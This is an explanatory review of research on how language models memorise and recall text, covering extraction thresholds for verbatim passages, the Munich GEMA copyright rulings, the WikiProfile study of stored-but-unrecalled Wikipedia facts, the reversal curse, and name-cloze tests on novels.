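Hayes and colleagues don't recommend values of n and p, because the tolerable risk depends on the content. A model that occasionally reveals personal data may do far more harm than one that often repeats stock phrases. They suggest estimating how many attempts an attacker could make and ensuring that extraction would take more. A developer could enforce this by limiting how often each user can query the model.

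Any such cutoff separates cases that hardly differ. The 12-token verse in the worked example has a probability of 0.073%, below the 0.1% that Cooper and colleagues required of suffixes in 2025, but it would pass if its difficult token had a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.2. The researchers chose 0.1% as a cautious standard of scientific evidence and noted that copyright law might need a different one, since a text that takes thousands of prompts to obtain may pose little practical risk.

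A threshold for memorisation is less arbitrary when it is based on the probability the model assigns to comparable text it can't have seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the ten-token suffixes of 7.54% of the older passages. The estimated rate for unseen passages was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

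This matters for poetry because many verses are closer to 10 tokens long than to 50. But the error rate for verse could well be lower, because Wikipedia probably contains more formulaic endings than Hafez.

Cooper and colleagues paired a book in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with a later one by the same author. After removing the later book's quotations from older texts, they used the probability of its most likely remaining suffix as the threshold for memorisation. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens, or an average probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per token. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model had a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts.

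More than half the novel therefore shows the same pattern as the worked example, on a much larger scale. These passages are more probable than any passage in the comparison book, so a researcher can identify them as memorised, but they are too improbable to appear in a realistic number of attempts. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is more probable than comparable unseen text and can be reliably reproduced within a realistic number of attempts.

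The 68.5% figure is less reliable than the 12.3% figure because it depends on a single comparison book. If Brown's later novel is harder to predict than the earlier one, the threshold is too low and some of the passages counted as memorised are merely predictable. However, 55.6% of the book still passes when the threshold is 100,000 times higher, so a modest mismatch between the two novels would not remove the gap.

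In 2025 a Munich court ruled on whether song lyrics memorised by a model count as copies. GEMA, a German society that represents composers, lyricists and publishers, had sued OpenAI over nine songs. Before the ruling, SpaceDaily reported the court's view that OpenAI had undisputedly trained on the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction under copyright law, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025). It ordered OpenAI to stop both, with fines of up to €250,000, as IRIS Merlin reports. OpenAI appealed in early December, and the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on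 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports. In that ruling, which was also not yet final, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original but still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

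## Wikipedia facts: stored, recognised, but not recalled

A model can store a fact and still fail to give it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with facts from Wikipedia. A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact (an empty shelf), or that it stored it but cannot reach it from the question (a lost key). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when given the text that precedes them on the original page. But when asked directly and answering without thinking first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts.

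### How WikiProfile tests a fact

Calderon and colleagues call their benchmark WikiProfile. It contains 2,150 facts, each linking two items on a Wikipedia page, such as a person and a date. The item that comes first in the text is the subject and the later one is the object. For example, the English rock band Oasis (the subject) played their first gig at the Boardwalk club (the object). A direct question asks for the object and a reverse question asks for the subject. Each fact has ten questions:

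| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the page on Oasis, which stops just before the club's name; or read the same text and answer a direct question |
| Recall | 4 | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", each in two wordings |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions with four options each |

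Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from a sample of 10,000 pages. It had instructions to choose objects that a reader could not guess from the preceding text, and it used Google Search to discard questions with more than one right answer. Calderon and colleagues then checked 237 suspect facts by hand and removed 43.

The study covered 13 models, all from 2025, with and without thinking. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers by meaning, not wording, so it accepted "approximately 160 million" for iPhone sales of 159.2 million. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of sampled responses.

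The grade for a question q is the share of correct answers, leaving out those too vague to judge:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A fact is encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It is known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions. The models always answered the encoding questions without thinking, to make it harder for them to work out a fact they had not stored.

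These definitions give five possible profiles. For the Oasis fact, they are:

- Encoding failure: the model cannot name the club even after reading the page up to that point, and it does not know the fact with or without thinking.
- Recall failure: the model can name the club after reading the page, but it misses at least one of the four recall questions even with thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model has encoded the fact but needs thinking to answer all four questions.
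- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and answers all four questions without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model cannot name the club from the page but answers all four questions with thinking, perhaps by working from the band's home city to its music clubs.

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
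|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The share of facts that a model has encoded but does not recall directly is 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. This includes both the encoded facts that the model fails to recall and those it recalls only with thinking. Larger Gemma models encode far more facts than smaller ones, but they cannot recall many of the added facts.

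A model might sometimes guess the object from the page without having stored it. Gemma 3 1B encodes only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely infer the object from the text, but a stronger model may do so more often. Testing a model on pages written after its training data ended would show how often it can infer the object.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes four out of four, so the first standard is much easier to meet. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each question of either kind, and the results are independent. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. The scoring rules alone would then produce a gap as large as GPT-5's.

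Calderon and colleagues deliberately set a looser standard for storing a fact than for knowing it. They argue that a single correct reproduction shows that a fact is stored, while someone who knows a fact should be able to give it in any wording and from either direction. They also repeated the analysis with thresholds other than 0.5. The percentages changed, but the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at a threshold of 0.99, and recall failures still made up a large share of the errors.

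Changing the threshold does not answer the objection, because one definition still requires one success and the other four. The separate scores for direct and reverse questions are more useful. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both wordings of the direct question for 83.0% of the facts it had encoded, and both wordings of the reverse question for 74.0%. It passed both directions, and so counted as knowing the fact, for about 65%. It therefore passed at least one direction for 83.0 + 74.0 − 65, or about 92%.

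GPT-5 fails on 35% of the facts it has encoded when it must recall them in both directions, but it would fail on only about 8% if either direction were enough. Most of its recall failures are therefore facts that it can recall in one direction but not the other. GPT-5 also misses 17% of the direct questions, which ask for the same object as the encoding questions, so direction doesn't explain the whole gap between encoding and recall.

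### Facts from rarely visited pages

Language models make more mistakes about obscure subjects. In GPT-5, popular and rare facts differ more in recall than in storage, although researchers have usually attributed these mistakes to a lack of capacity to store rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the popular facts and 90.7% of the rare ones, a gap of about 8 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones and 52.9% of the rare ones, a gap of about 25 points.

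Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is recalling them. The numbers support this as a description of where the errors occur, since out of 100 rare facts, GPT-5 fails to encode about 9 and encodes but does not directly recall about 43.

However, these results do not show that rarity harms recall more than storage. Encoding scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a large difference in percentage points. Rarity raises encoding failures almost sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.3%, but only about doubles recall failures, from 22.2% to 47.1%.

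A single memory strength could also produce this pattern. If rare facts leave weaker traces, many of those traces could be strong enough to pass the encoding test, which gives a long cue, but too weak to pass four questions that lack that cue. The results for rare facts can therefore be explained without treating storage and access as separate properties. The results for reverse questions are harder to explain by memory strength alone.

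### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it could not name her son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is named after a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one it learned. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named correctly and asked for the celebrity child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success.

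Famous people appear in text more often than their parents, and nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training data named them. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact came with 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time when it had learned the facts with the description first, but never when it had learned them with the name first.

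When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. With the book passages, a more sensitive measure detected memory that a single answer had missed. Here it detected none in the reverse direction, although the model could give the fact in its original order about half the time.

The way models learn explains this. Training on a sentence that mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk club makes the club more probable after the band, but the model never has to predict the band from the club. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models fail on reversed facts because of this bias towards one order, not because they misunderstand how a relation and its inverse are connected. When the training data contained both orders, the models were almost equally accurate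 in both directions.

The effect is much smaller for WikiProfile's facts, presumably because pretraining data contains many of them in both orders. The next table shows the effect of letting the model choose from four options, giving the percentage of encoded facts that each model answered correctly without thinking.

| Model | Open question, direct | Open question, reverse | Multiple choice, direct | Multiple choice, reverse |
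|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 |

GPT-5 scored 9 points lower on reverse open questions than on direct ones, but almost 5 points higher on reverse multiple-choice questions. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse than on direct multiple-choice questions, and the other four did about equally well on both.

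Direct questions share an answer with the encoding questions, so selecting only encoded facts could favour them. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on all the facts. Open-ended reverse questions were still harder than direct ones, and the difference was still much smaller or absent in multiple choice.

They conclude that the models store the association in both directions but can recall it in only one. The results could also be explained by the answer options letting the model use the direction it learned. Given the names of four bands, a model can start from each band and check whether the Boardwalk club fits, so it never has to get from the club to the band.

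### Options as cues

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six smaller open models on the same kind of invented celebrity facts, controlling whether the name or the description came first. They then asked the models open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models when the question contained the description and the answer was the name.

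| Order in the training sentences | Open question | Multiple choice (guessing scores 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The first row resembles the Hafez results, with almost no recall but good recognition. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice scores to between 53% and 71%, which is still far above recall.

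The second row shows the opposite. The models could write the name when given only the description, but did little better than guessing when they had to pick the same name from a list of four. Tulving found the same kind of recognition failure in people.

Lin and colleagues looked for the cause by asking the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Whether the question asked for a name or a description, the models mostly began that fact with a name from the question or its options. This works if the training sentence began with the name, but the name is a poor cue if the sentence began with the description.

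In one case, Llama 2 13B had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Although the question included the description that should have led to Hawthorne, the model began its answer with another name on the list, writing that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work, and chose Pendleton. As with the scrambled words in the Hafez test, adding the right answer to the prompt prevented the model from giving it.

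These results weaken the claim that WikiProfile shows models store associations in both directions. Models could be scoring high on reverse multiple-choice questions because they start from the options, which in these questions are the subjects and came first on the page. This could also explain why reverse questions are often easier than direct ones in this format.

Evidence from inside models supports this. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse by hiding words and making the model predict them from the words on both sides. The methods worked only if training sometimes hid the subject; otherwise, accuracy on reversed facts fell to zero.

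Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other. The researchers suggest that the models had stored two separate entries. The comparison used only 20 facts and could have missed a more complicated link. Still, it does not support the idea that learning a fact in one order creates a single memory that works in both.

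A model can also choose correctly by elimination, without knowledge of the fact. Reverse questions often need extra information to have only one answer, and this can help a model rule out options. One such question is which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model can answer it from knowledge of who directed the films on the list, without using the detail about the festival.

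Calderon and colleagues tried to stop models from answering by elimination by using distractors of the same type and on similar themes. They also varied the position of the right answer and required a majority of correct choices for both wordings. A model guessing independently each time would pass that test for fewer than one fact in a thousand. But the test is less effective at ruling out clues, because a model that used the same clue to pick the right option each time would always pass without recognising the fact.

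### A long cue can matter more than a list of options

Letting GPT-5.2 choose a verse of Hafez instead of writing it roughly doubled its score. On WikiProfile's direct questions, adding four answer options raised GPT-5's score by only 3 points and slightly lowered GPT-4.1's.

GPT-5 did better at writing an answer after a long original context than at choosing it from a list without that context. It encoded 95.3% of all the facts, meaning it could produce them when given the original context. In multiple choice, it passed 86.0% of these encoded facts in the direct form and 90.7% in the reverse form. Even if it had also passed every fact it had not encoded, its overall scores would have been about 87% and 91%. The rule for counting a fact as encoded is also more lenient than the rule for passing multiple choice, though.

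The difference from poetry probably has two causes, one of which is the cue. The Hafez test gave the model a single verse surrounded by instructions, while WikiProfile's encoding questions reproduce at least 30 words of the page in their original order. Longer cues also helped with book passages and the Hubble biographies.

The other cause is that the answers are short. The model has to produce a name, a date or a number, often only a few tokens long, and the grader accepts small variations. A list of options therefore helps much less when the answer is "the Boardwalk club" than when it is a line by Hafez.

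Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the model a whole ghazal up to the missing verse. If the completion score rose close to the multiple-choice score, the short cue would explain most of the Hafez gap. If it hardly changed, the cause would more likely be weak storage or the difficulty of producing a whole verse exactly.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in recall, in 104 tests, between questions that kept Wikipedia's wording and more conversational versions. But the wording can matter greatly when the prompt contains a competing answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. With an ordinary question, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B never favoured the true capital. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the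 model favoured the true capital 95.0% of the time.

The model had evidently stored the capitals, so its score of zero with the ordinary question does not measure storage. Users often want a model to follow a statement in the prompt, but when it does so, its answer is a poor test of its memory.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking allowed GPT-5 to recall about 64% of the facts that it had encoded but could not recall directly. For Gemini 3 Pro the figure was 58%, and for models trained to think it was generally between 40% and 65%. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest, as GPT-5's scores on the facts it had encoded show:

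| Facts or questions | Without thinking | Knowable with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Popular facts | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| Rare facts | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Direct questions | 83.0% | 95.0% |
| Reverse questions | 74.0% | 93.0% |

The second column slightly overstates what GPT-5 would achieve with thinking on, because it also counts facts the model got right only without thinking.

A correct answer after thinking does not prove that the model retrieved a stored fact. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so one of them is more likely to be right. It might also let the model infer the answer from other facts. For example, a model could recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk hosted new bands there, and combine the two.

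More varied answers should raise the chance that at least one of eight is correct, but should not make the model consistently right. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think improved on both measures. The larger Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were prompted to reason step by step, more often gave at least one correct answer but were less consistent. Greater variety may therefore account for much of the Gemma models' gain, but it cannot fully explain the gains of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

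To distinguish inference from recall, Calderon and colleagues compared facts the models had encoded with facts they had not. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts but fewer than 20% of the unencoded ones. They acknowledge that inference could produce some of this difference, since a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. But they argue that retrieving a stored answer is the simpler explanation, because each question asks about a single fact and needs no chain of reasoning.

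This is persuasive for most of the facts, but a model can also combine inference and recall. It could use what it knows about Manchester to think of several clubs and then recognise the right one. Generation-recognition theory describes recall as these two steps, and thinking would give the model room to do both.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines what models write when they think about simple factual questions. They rarely work through a derivation, and often list facts related to the subject. The model may be writing its own cues, which replace some of the context missing from the question. The paper calls this factual priming. It also tests whether extra text helps regardless of content, by giving the model more computation before it answers. For this test, the thinking is replaced with a short meaningless sequence. Because the facts a model lists can be false, the paper also examines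 how false facts in the thinking affect the final answer.

### Answers that a model ranks correctly but does not give

Some stored facts may be out of reach even when researchers sample many answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge by ranking possible answers to a question. For each question, they take all the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and define knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher:

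K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

The ranking can use the model's output, such as the probability it assigns to each answer or its own judgement of whether the answer is true. It can also use a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. If K is higher with the probe, the model contains information about which answers are correct that does not show in its output.

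Gekhman and colleagues compared the rankings for three models and four kinds of fact. The probe gave the higher average K in all 12 combinations. The average difference was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. In some cases, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never generated a correct answer in the sampling that *Inside-Out* reports.

Of the outside measures, asking the model whether an answer was true worked best. Models could therefore verify answers that they were unlikely to generate, which is another gap between recognition and recall. A user without access to the probe's signal could still uncover some of the hidden knowledge by suggesting the answer and asking whether it was true.

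A probe can show that a model's internal activity differs between right and wrong answers, but not that the model could use that difference when it writes. Because the test supplies the answers, the activity may reflect how plausible each one is as well as any memory of the fact. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden facts need the right context to be recalled, and that a prompt resembling the original page might elicit them. Testing the same facts with both probes and such prompts would show how many the model cannot recall from any prompt and how many it fails to recall only when asked a bare question.

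Fouilhé and colleagues report a simpler version of the same contrast in much smaller models. Before adding false statements to the prompts, they tested 31 open models on six kinds of fact, including capitals and who wrote particular books. The smallest models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families recalled little. Nine models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any of 500 books.

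The researchers then compared the probability of each true answer with that of one random wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on average. Every model scored at least 50% on every kind of fact, including the nine models that had named no authors. One score near 50% would not show that a model recognised the answers, but if all nine were guessing, several should have scored below 50%. This is weaker evidence than nine independent experiments would give, because the models answered the same questions and many had the same training data.

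Fouilhé and colleagues take these scores to mean that the models' parameters favour the correct answer. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the models failed completely to name authors because the information was not stored. Both statements can be true only if "stored" means remembered well enough to produce the name, since a weak association could make the right author more probable than a random one but still not the most probable answer. The preference might also come from general knowledge, because a French title makes a French author more likely even if the book was not in the training data. Using distractors who wrote similar books in the same language would help to distinguish these explanations.

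## Novels: naming the book, supplying a missing name, continuing the passage

When shown a short passage from one of 20 well-known English books, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the correct title and author 92.3% of the time, but it supplied a missing character's name only 38.6% of the time. Both tests fall between choosing from a list and reciting, because the model must produce the answer itself, but only a few words of it. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu et al., 2025) compared them with a continuation test on matching excerpts and found that scores fell as the tests required more specific knowledge of the passage. However, a model can often name a book, and sometimes guess a missing name, without having memorised the book's wording.

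### How name cloze works

The missing-name test, or name cloze, began as a way to find out which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned. OpenAI had not published their training data, and its interface did not give the token probabilities that researchers would otherwise have used. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and, as far as their software could tell, no other names. They masked the name and asked the model for it, telling it in the prompt that the passage was in its training data and that it had to guess.

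In one passage with the name removed, a man goes to the farm with his family after heavy rains, carrying seed-yams, hoes and machetes. GPT-4 correctly named him as Okonkwo, the main character of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would have been right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the test using only the passages and got none right.

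Chang and colleagues concluded that the test requires knowledge of the book, not just of English. They also classed it as a test of exact memorisation, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Someone who had read only a summary of *Things Fall Apart* could connect the yams with its farming village and answer Okonkwo.

GPT-4 supplied 98% of the missing names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first Harry Potter novel and 62% in *Pride and Prejudice*. Srivastava and colleagues point out that common names such as Alice are over-represented in these passages. This probably inflates the score for *Alice*. For novels from English-speaking countries outside the United States and Britain, GPT-4 averaged 2.0%.

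Chang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage from each book and asked when the book came out. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. They suggest that the model may recognise a passage as coming from, for example, *Pride and Prejudice* and then give the date it has learned for that book. They also asked how much time passes within a passage, which can't be answered from general facts about the book, and found no statistically significant advantage for books with higher name-cloze scores.

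### The replication in English and French

In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) gave the same English passages to smaller open models and built a similar test from 575 French books. In English, the Mistral models scored just under 1% and the other open models 0.27% or less, whereas GPT-4 had averaged 6.8% and ChatGPT 2.5%. Scores were close to zero for most books. The few exceptions were well-known books, and *Alice* usually had the highest score.

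Scores tended to be higher for books that were out of copyright, were science fiction or fantasy, or were popular on the web. GPT-4, for example, scored 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy but 2.9% on romance. Its accuracy on a book correlated at about 0.54 with the number of Google results for phrases from that book. For models that got almost nothing right, the correlation was weak or absent. In French, books out of copyright had a smaller advantage, and the highest scores were for children's literature or historical fiction, depending on the model.

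Memory may not fully explain the effect of genre. Fantasy novels contain invented words, such as "Quidditch" and "Muggles", that identify the book even though they are not names of people. The software also failed to remove some names, including Voldemort and Hogwarts. A character's way of speaking, such as Hagrid's dialect in Harry Potter, can also be a clue.

A model that identifies the book can guess that the missing name is the main character's. Zhang and colleagues found that this guess would be right for 29.48% of the English passages. A model that identified every book and always guessed the main character would score more than four times GPT-4's average without having memorised any sentences.

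The open models might have scored low because they misunderstood the prompt. To test this, the researchers trained Mistral 7B further on name-cloze examples from out-of-copyright books. Further training had restored a tuned Llama model's ability to continue *Alice*, but it raised Mistral's average score only from 0.83% to 0.89%.

A model may not need the full text of a book to do well. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 versions of OLMo 7B, saved at different points in training, on four books. Accuracy on *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, both out of copyright, rose sharply near the end of training, when the researchers think the model was trained on the complete texts. On J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, which is in copyright, the earliest version already gave a correct answer. The researchers suggest that it learned from quotations across the web.

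The full text does seem to help, though. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) compared 12,916 books and found higher name-cloze accuracy for those in the pirated collection Books3. The difference was larger for less popular books, as one would expect if models can learn popular ones from other sources. Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that name cloze is a very narrow measure of a model's performance, but this matters less when the question is what the model remembers.

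### Three tests on the same excerpts

OWL contains excerpts from 20 English books, including *Alice*, *Dracula*, *Dune* and the last Harry Potter novel. Srivastava and colleagues matched each excerpt with the same passage in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the excerpts into Sesotho, Setswana, Yoruba, Malagasy, Tahitian and Maithili. They found no published translations of the books in these six languages, so the models are unlikely to have seen the passages in them.

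In the naming test, a model must give both the title and the author of a passage. This combines recognition with recall, since the model has to identify the text and then produce a title that is not in the prompt. In name cloze, it must supply the masked name. In the continuation test, it receives the first half of the passage and writes the rest. Half of the English passages with a character's name have fewer than 50 tokens, so the model often receives fewer than 25.

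The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama, it also shows how often the model correctly named the book when the character's name was masked.

| Passages | GPT-4o names the book | GPT-4o supplies the name | Llama names the book | Llama names the book, name masked | Llama supplies the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 92.3 | 38.6 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 23.3 |
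| Published translations | 83.4 | 19.7 | 47.1 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| New translations | 69.4 | 6.3 | 46.2 | 8.4 | 1.8 |

As a control, Srivastava and colleagues used books published in 2024, which the models had probably not seen. Across all models, accuracy on these books was 0.1% for naming and 1.5% for name cloze. Llama's 1.8% on the new translations is therefore little evidence of memory, but GPT-4o's 6.3% probably is evidence of it.

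GPT-4o can't have memorised the exact words in the prompt, because the translation was new. It may have connected the passage with the English wording it remembered, or remembered who was in the scene. Identifying the book and guessing a character would also sometimes give the right name.

### How much the character's name gives away

Llama did better at naming the book than at name cloze, partly because passages in the ordinary naming test still contain the character's name. In English, it named the book for 76.2% of passages and supplied the missing name for 23.3%, a gap of 53 points. The gap was only about 21 points when both tests used the masked passages. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that name cloze fits poorly with how models generate text, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

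Character names matter even more in the new translations, where masking them cut Llama's accuracy at naming the book from 46.2% to 8.4%. The average across all models fell from 36.5% to 6.7%, so much of the apparent recall across languages may come from names that remain recognisable in translation.

The results for OLMo support this. Its developers reportedly pretrained it only on English, yet it named the book for more than 22% of passages in five of the six new languages. Those five use the Latin alphabet, in which a translation can leave a name like "Alice" unchanged. The exception was Maithili, which was written in a different script.

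Even the 6.7% average may include lucky guesses. A model that always answered *Pride and Prejudice* would be right for 100 of the 1,594 masked passages, or 6.3%. Models tend to guess that title, which was the most common wrong answer for masked English passages and one of the three most common in Maithili. The 2024 books don't measure how often such guesses succeed, because a famous classic is never the right answer for them.

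The language of a passage also influenced the guesses. The most common wrong answer for masked Yoruba passages was *Things Fall Apart*, by a Nigerian author. For Setswana, *The No. 1 Ladies' Detective Agency*, which is set in Botswana, was among the most common. Neither book is in OWL, so these guesses did not raise the scores.

But guessing doesn't explain everything. Srivastava and colleagues also tested passages that had never contained a character's name. In the new translations, all nine models they compared identified *Alice* from more than 17% of these passages, and the best did so from 70%. *Alice* was not among the three most common wrong answers in any of those languages. The book's events are unusual enough to identify it without names. No model identified John Green's *Paper Towns* from more than 4% of such passages in the new translations or 25% in English.

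Models can often name a book even when the words of a passage are shuffled. Shuffling the published translations lowered average naming accuracy by only about six or seven percentage points. In English, it lowered accuracy at supplying a missing name (name cloze) by as much as 11.7 points, although unshuffled scores on that test were already much lower. This suggests that vocabulary is often enough to identify a book, while supplying a name depends more on word order. The larger drop does not show that a model had memorised the sentence, because shuffling can also hide who is doing what.

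Replacing names with other names has a similar effect to masking them. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, asked models to identify the source of scenes from novels, films and television series. Accuracy fell most when the replacement names came from another culture, as when Sheldon and Amy became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. In a related test, GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying speakers in television dialogue dropped from 78.2% to 32.0% when the names changed. People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the altered scenes still contained enough information to answer.

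Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drop to models losing access to verbatim memory, which preserves exact wording, as opposed to gist memory, which preserves meaning. But a new name also stops a model from using information it has learned about the character, so a model trained on episode summaries that describe Sheldon's habits would also do worse.

### Do the tests measure the same thing?

If all three tests measured memorisation on a single scale, they should rank models and passages in roughly the same order. The model rankings do mostly agree. Llama 3.1 70B beat the 8-billion-parameter version on all three tests, and GPT-4o did best overall. This is weak support for a single scale, because larger models also have better reading comprehension and more knowledge of books.

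The continuation scores are hard to compare with the others because Srivastava and colleagues used ChrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words the output shares with the true continuation. Llama scored 25.4 out of 100 on English passages containing a character's name, against an average of 18.7 across models on the 2024 books. The difference suggests some memory, but it doesn't show how many passages the model recited. The researchers did not run the test on the new translations, because there was no standard wording to compare answers with.

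The scores can also understate what the model has stored. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that the model's base version generated hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, one of the books in OWL, almost word for word from the first sentence.

The order of difficulty can also be explained without appealing to memory strength. Every passage in a book has the same title and author, which reviews and study guides repeat. A main character's name is the answer for many passages, but an exact continuation is usually the answer for only one. A model therefore has many more chances to learn a book's title and author than to learn how a particular passage continues.

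The passages that are easiest on one test are not always easiest on another. Among the new translations, GPT-4o named the book least accurately in Maithili (66.5%) and most accurately in Sesotho (76.9%), but its best name-cloze score was in Maithili (10.5%). The script may explain this too, since a name in unfamiliar letters is a poorer clue to the book, and name cloze removes the name from every version.

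Zhang and colleagues compared name cloze with continuation in a small pilot. They gave ChatGPT ten tokens from each passage and counted how many of the next ten it got right. The two scores correlated at 0.77 across four books, but with so few books, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that high about one time in nine.

*The Silmarillion* scored lower on continuation than its name-cloze result suggests. Melkor was the answer to eight name-cloze passages, but ChatGPT never gave that name. It answered Aragorn, a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, four times, and he was never the right answer. It seems to have recognised Tolkien's world and guessed a character from it.

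These averages do not show whether the passages a model can identify are also the ones it can fill in or continue. To find out, researchers would need to compare the three results for each passage, with the same names masked throughout. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran all three kinds of test on the same 40 stories to exclude those that any of six models had memorised, but they do not report scores for the separate tests. The tests wrongly flagged some passages as memorised because the missing names were easy to guess, and the researchers replaced one story for that reason.

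Knowledge of the plot could still help a model supply a name, even when there are results for each passage. Some multiple-choice tests are a better measure of memory for wording because they require the model to tell the original passage from a paraphrase with the same names and events.

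## Multiple-choice tests for training data: what a correct choice proves

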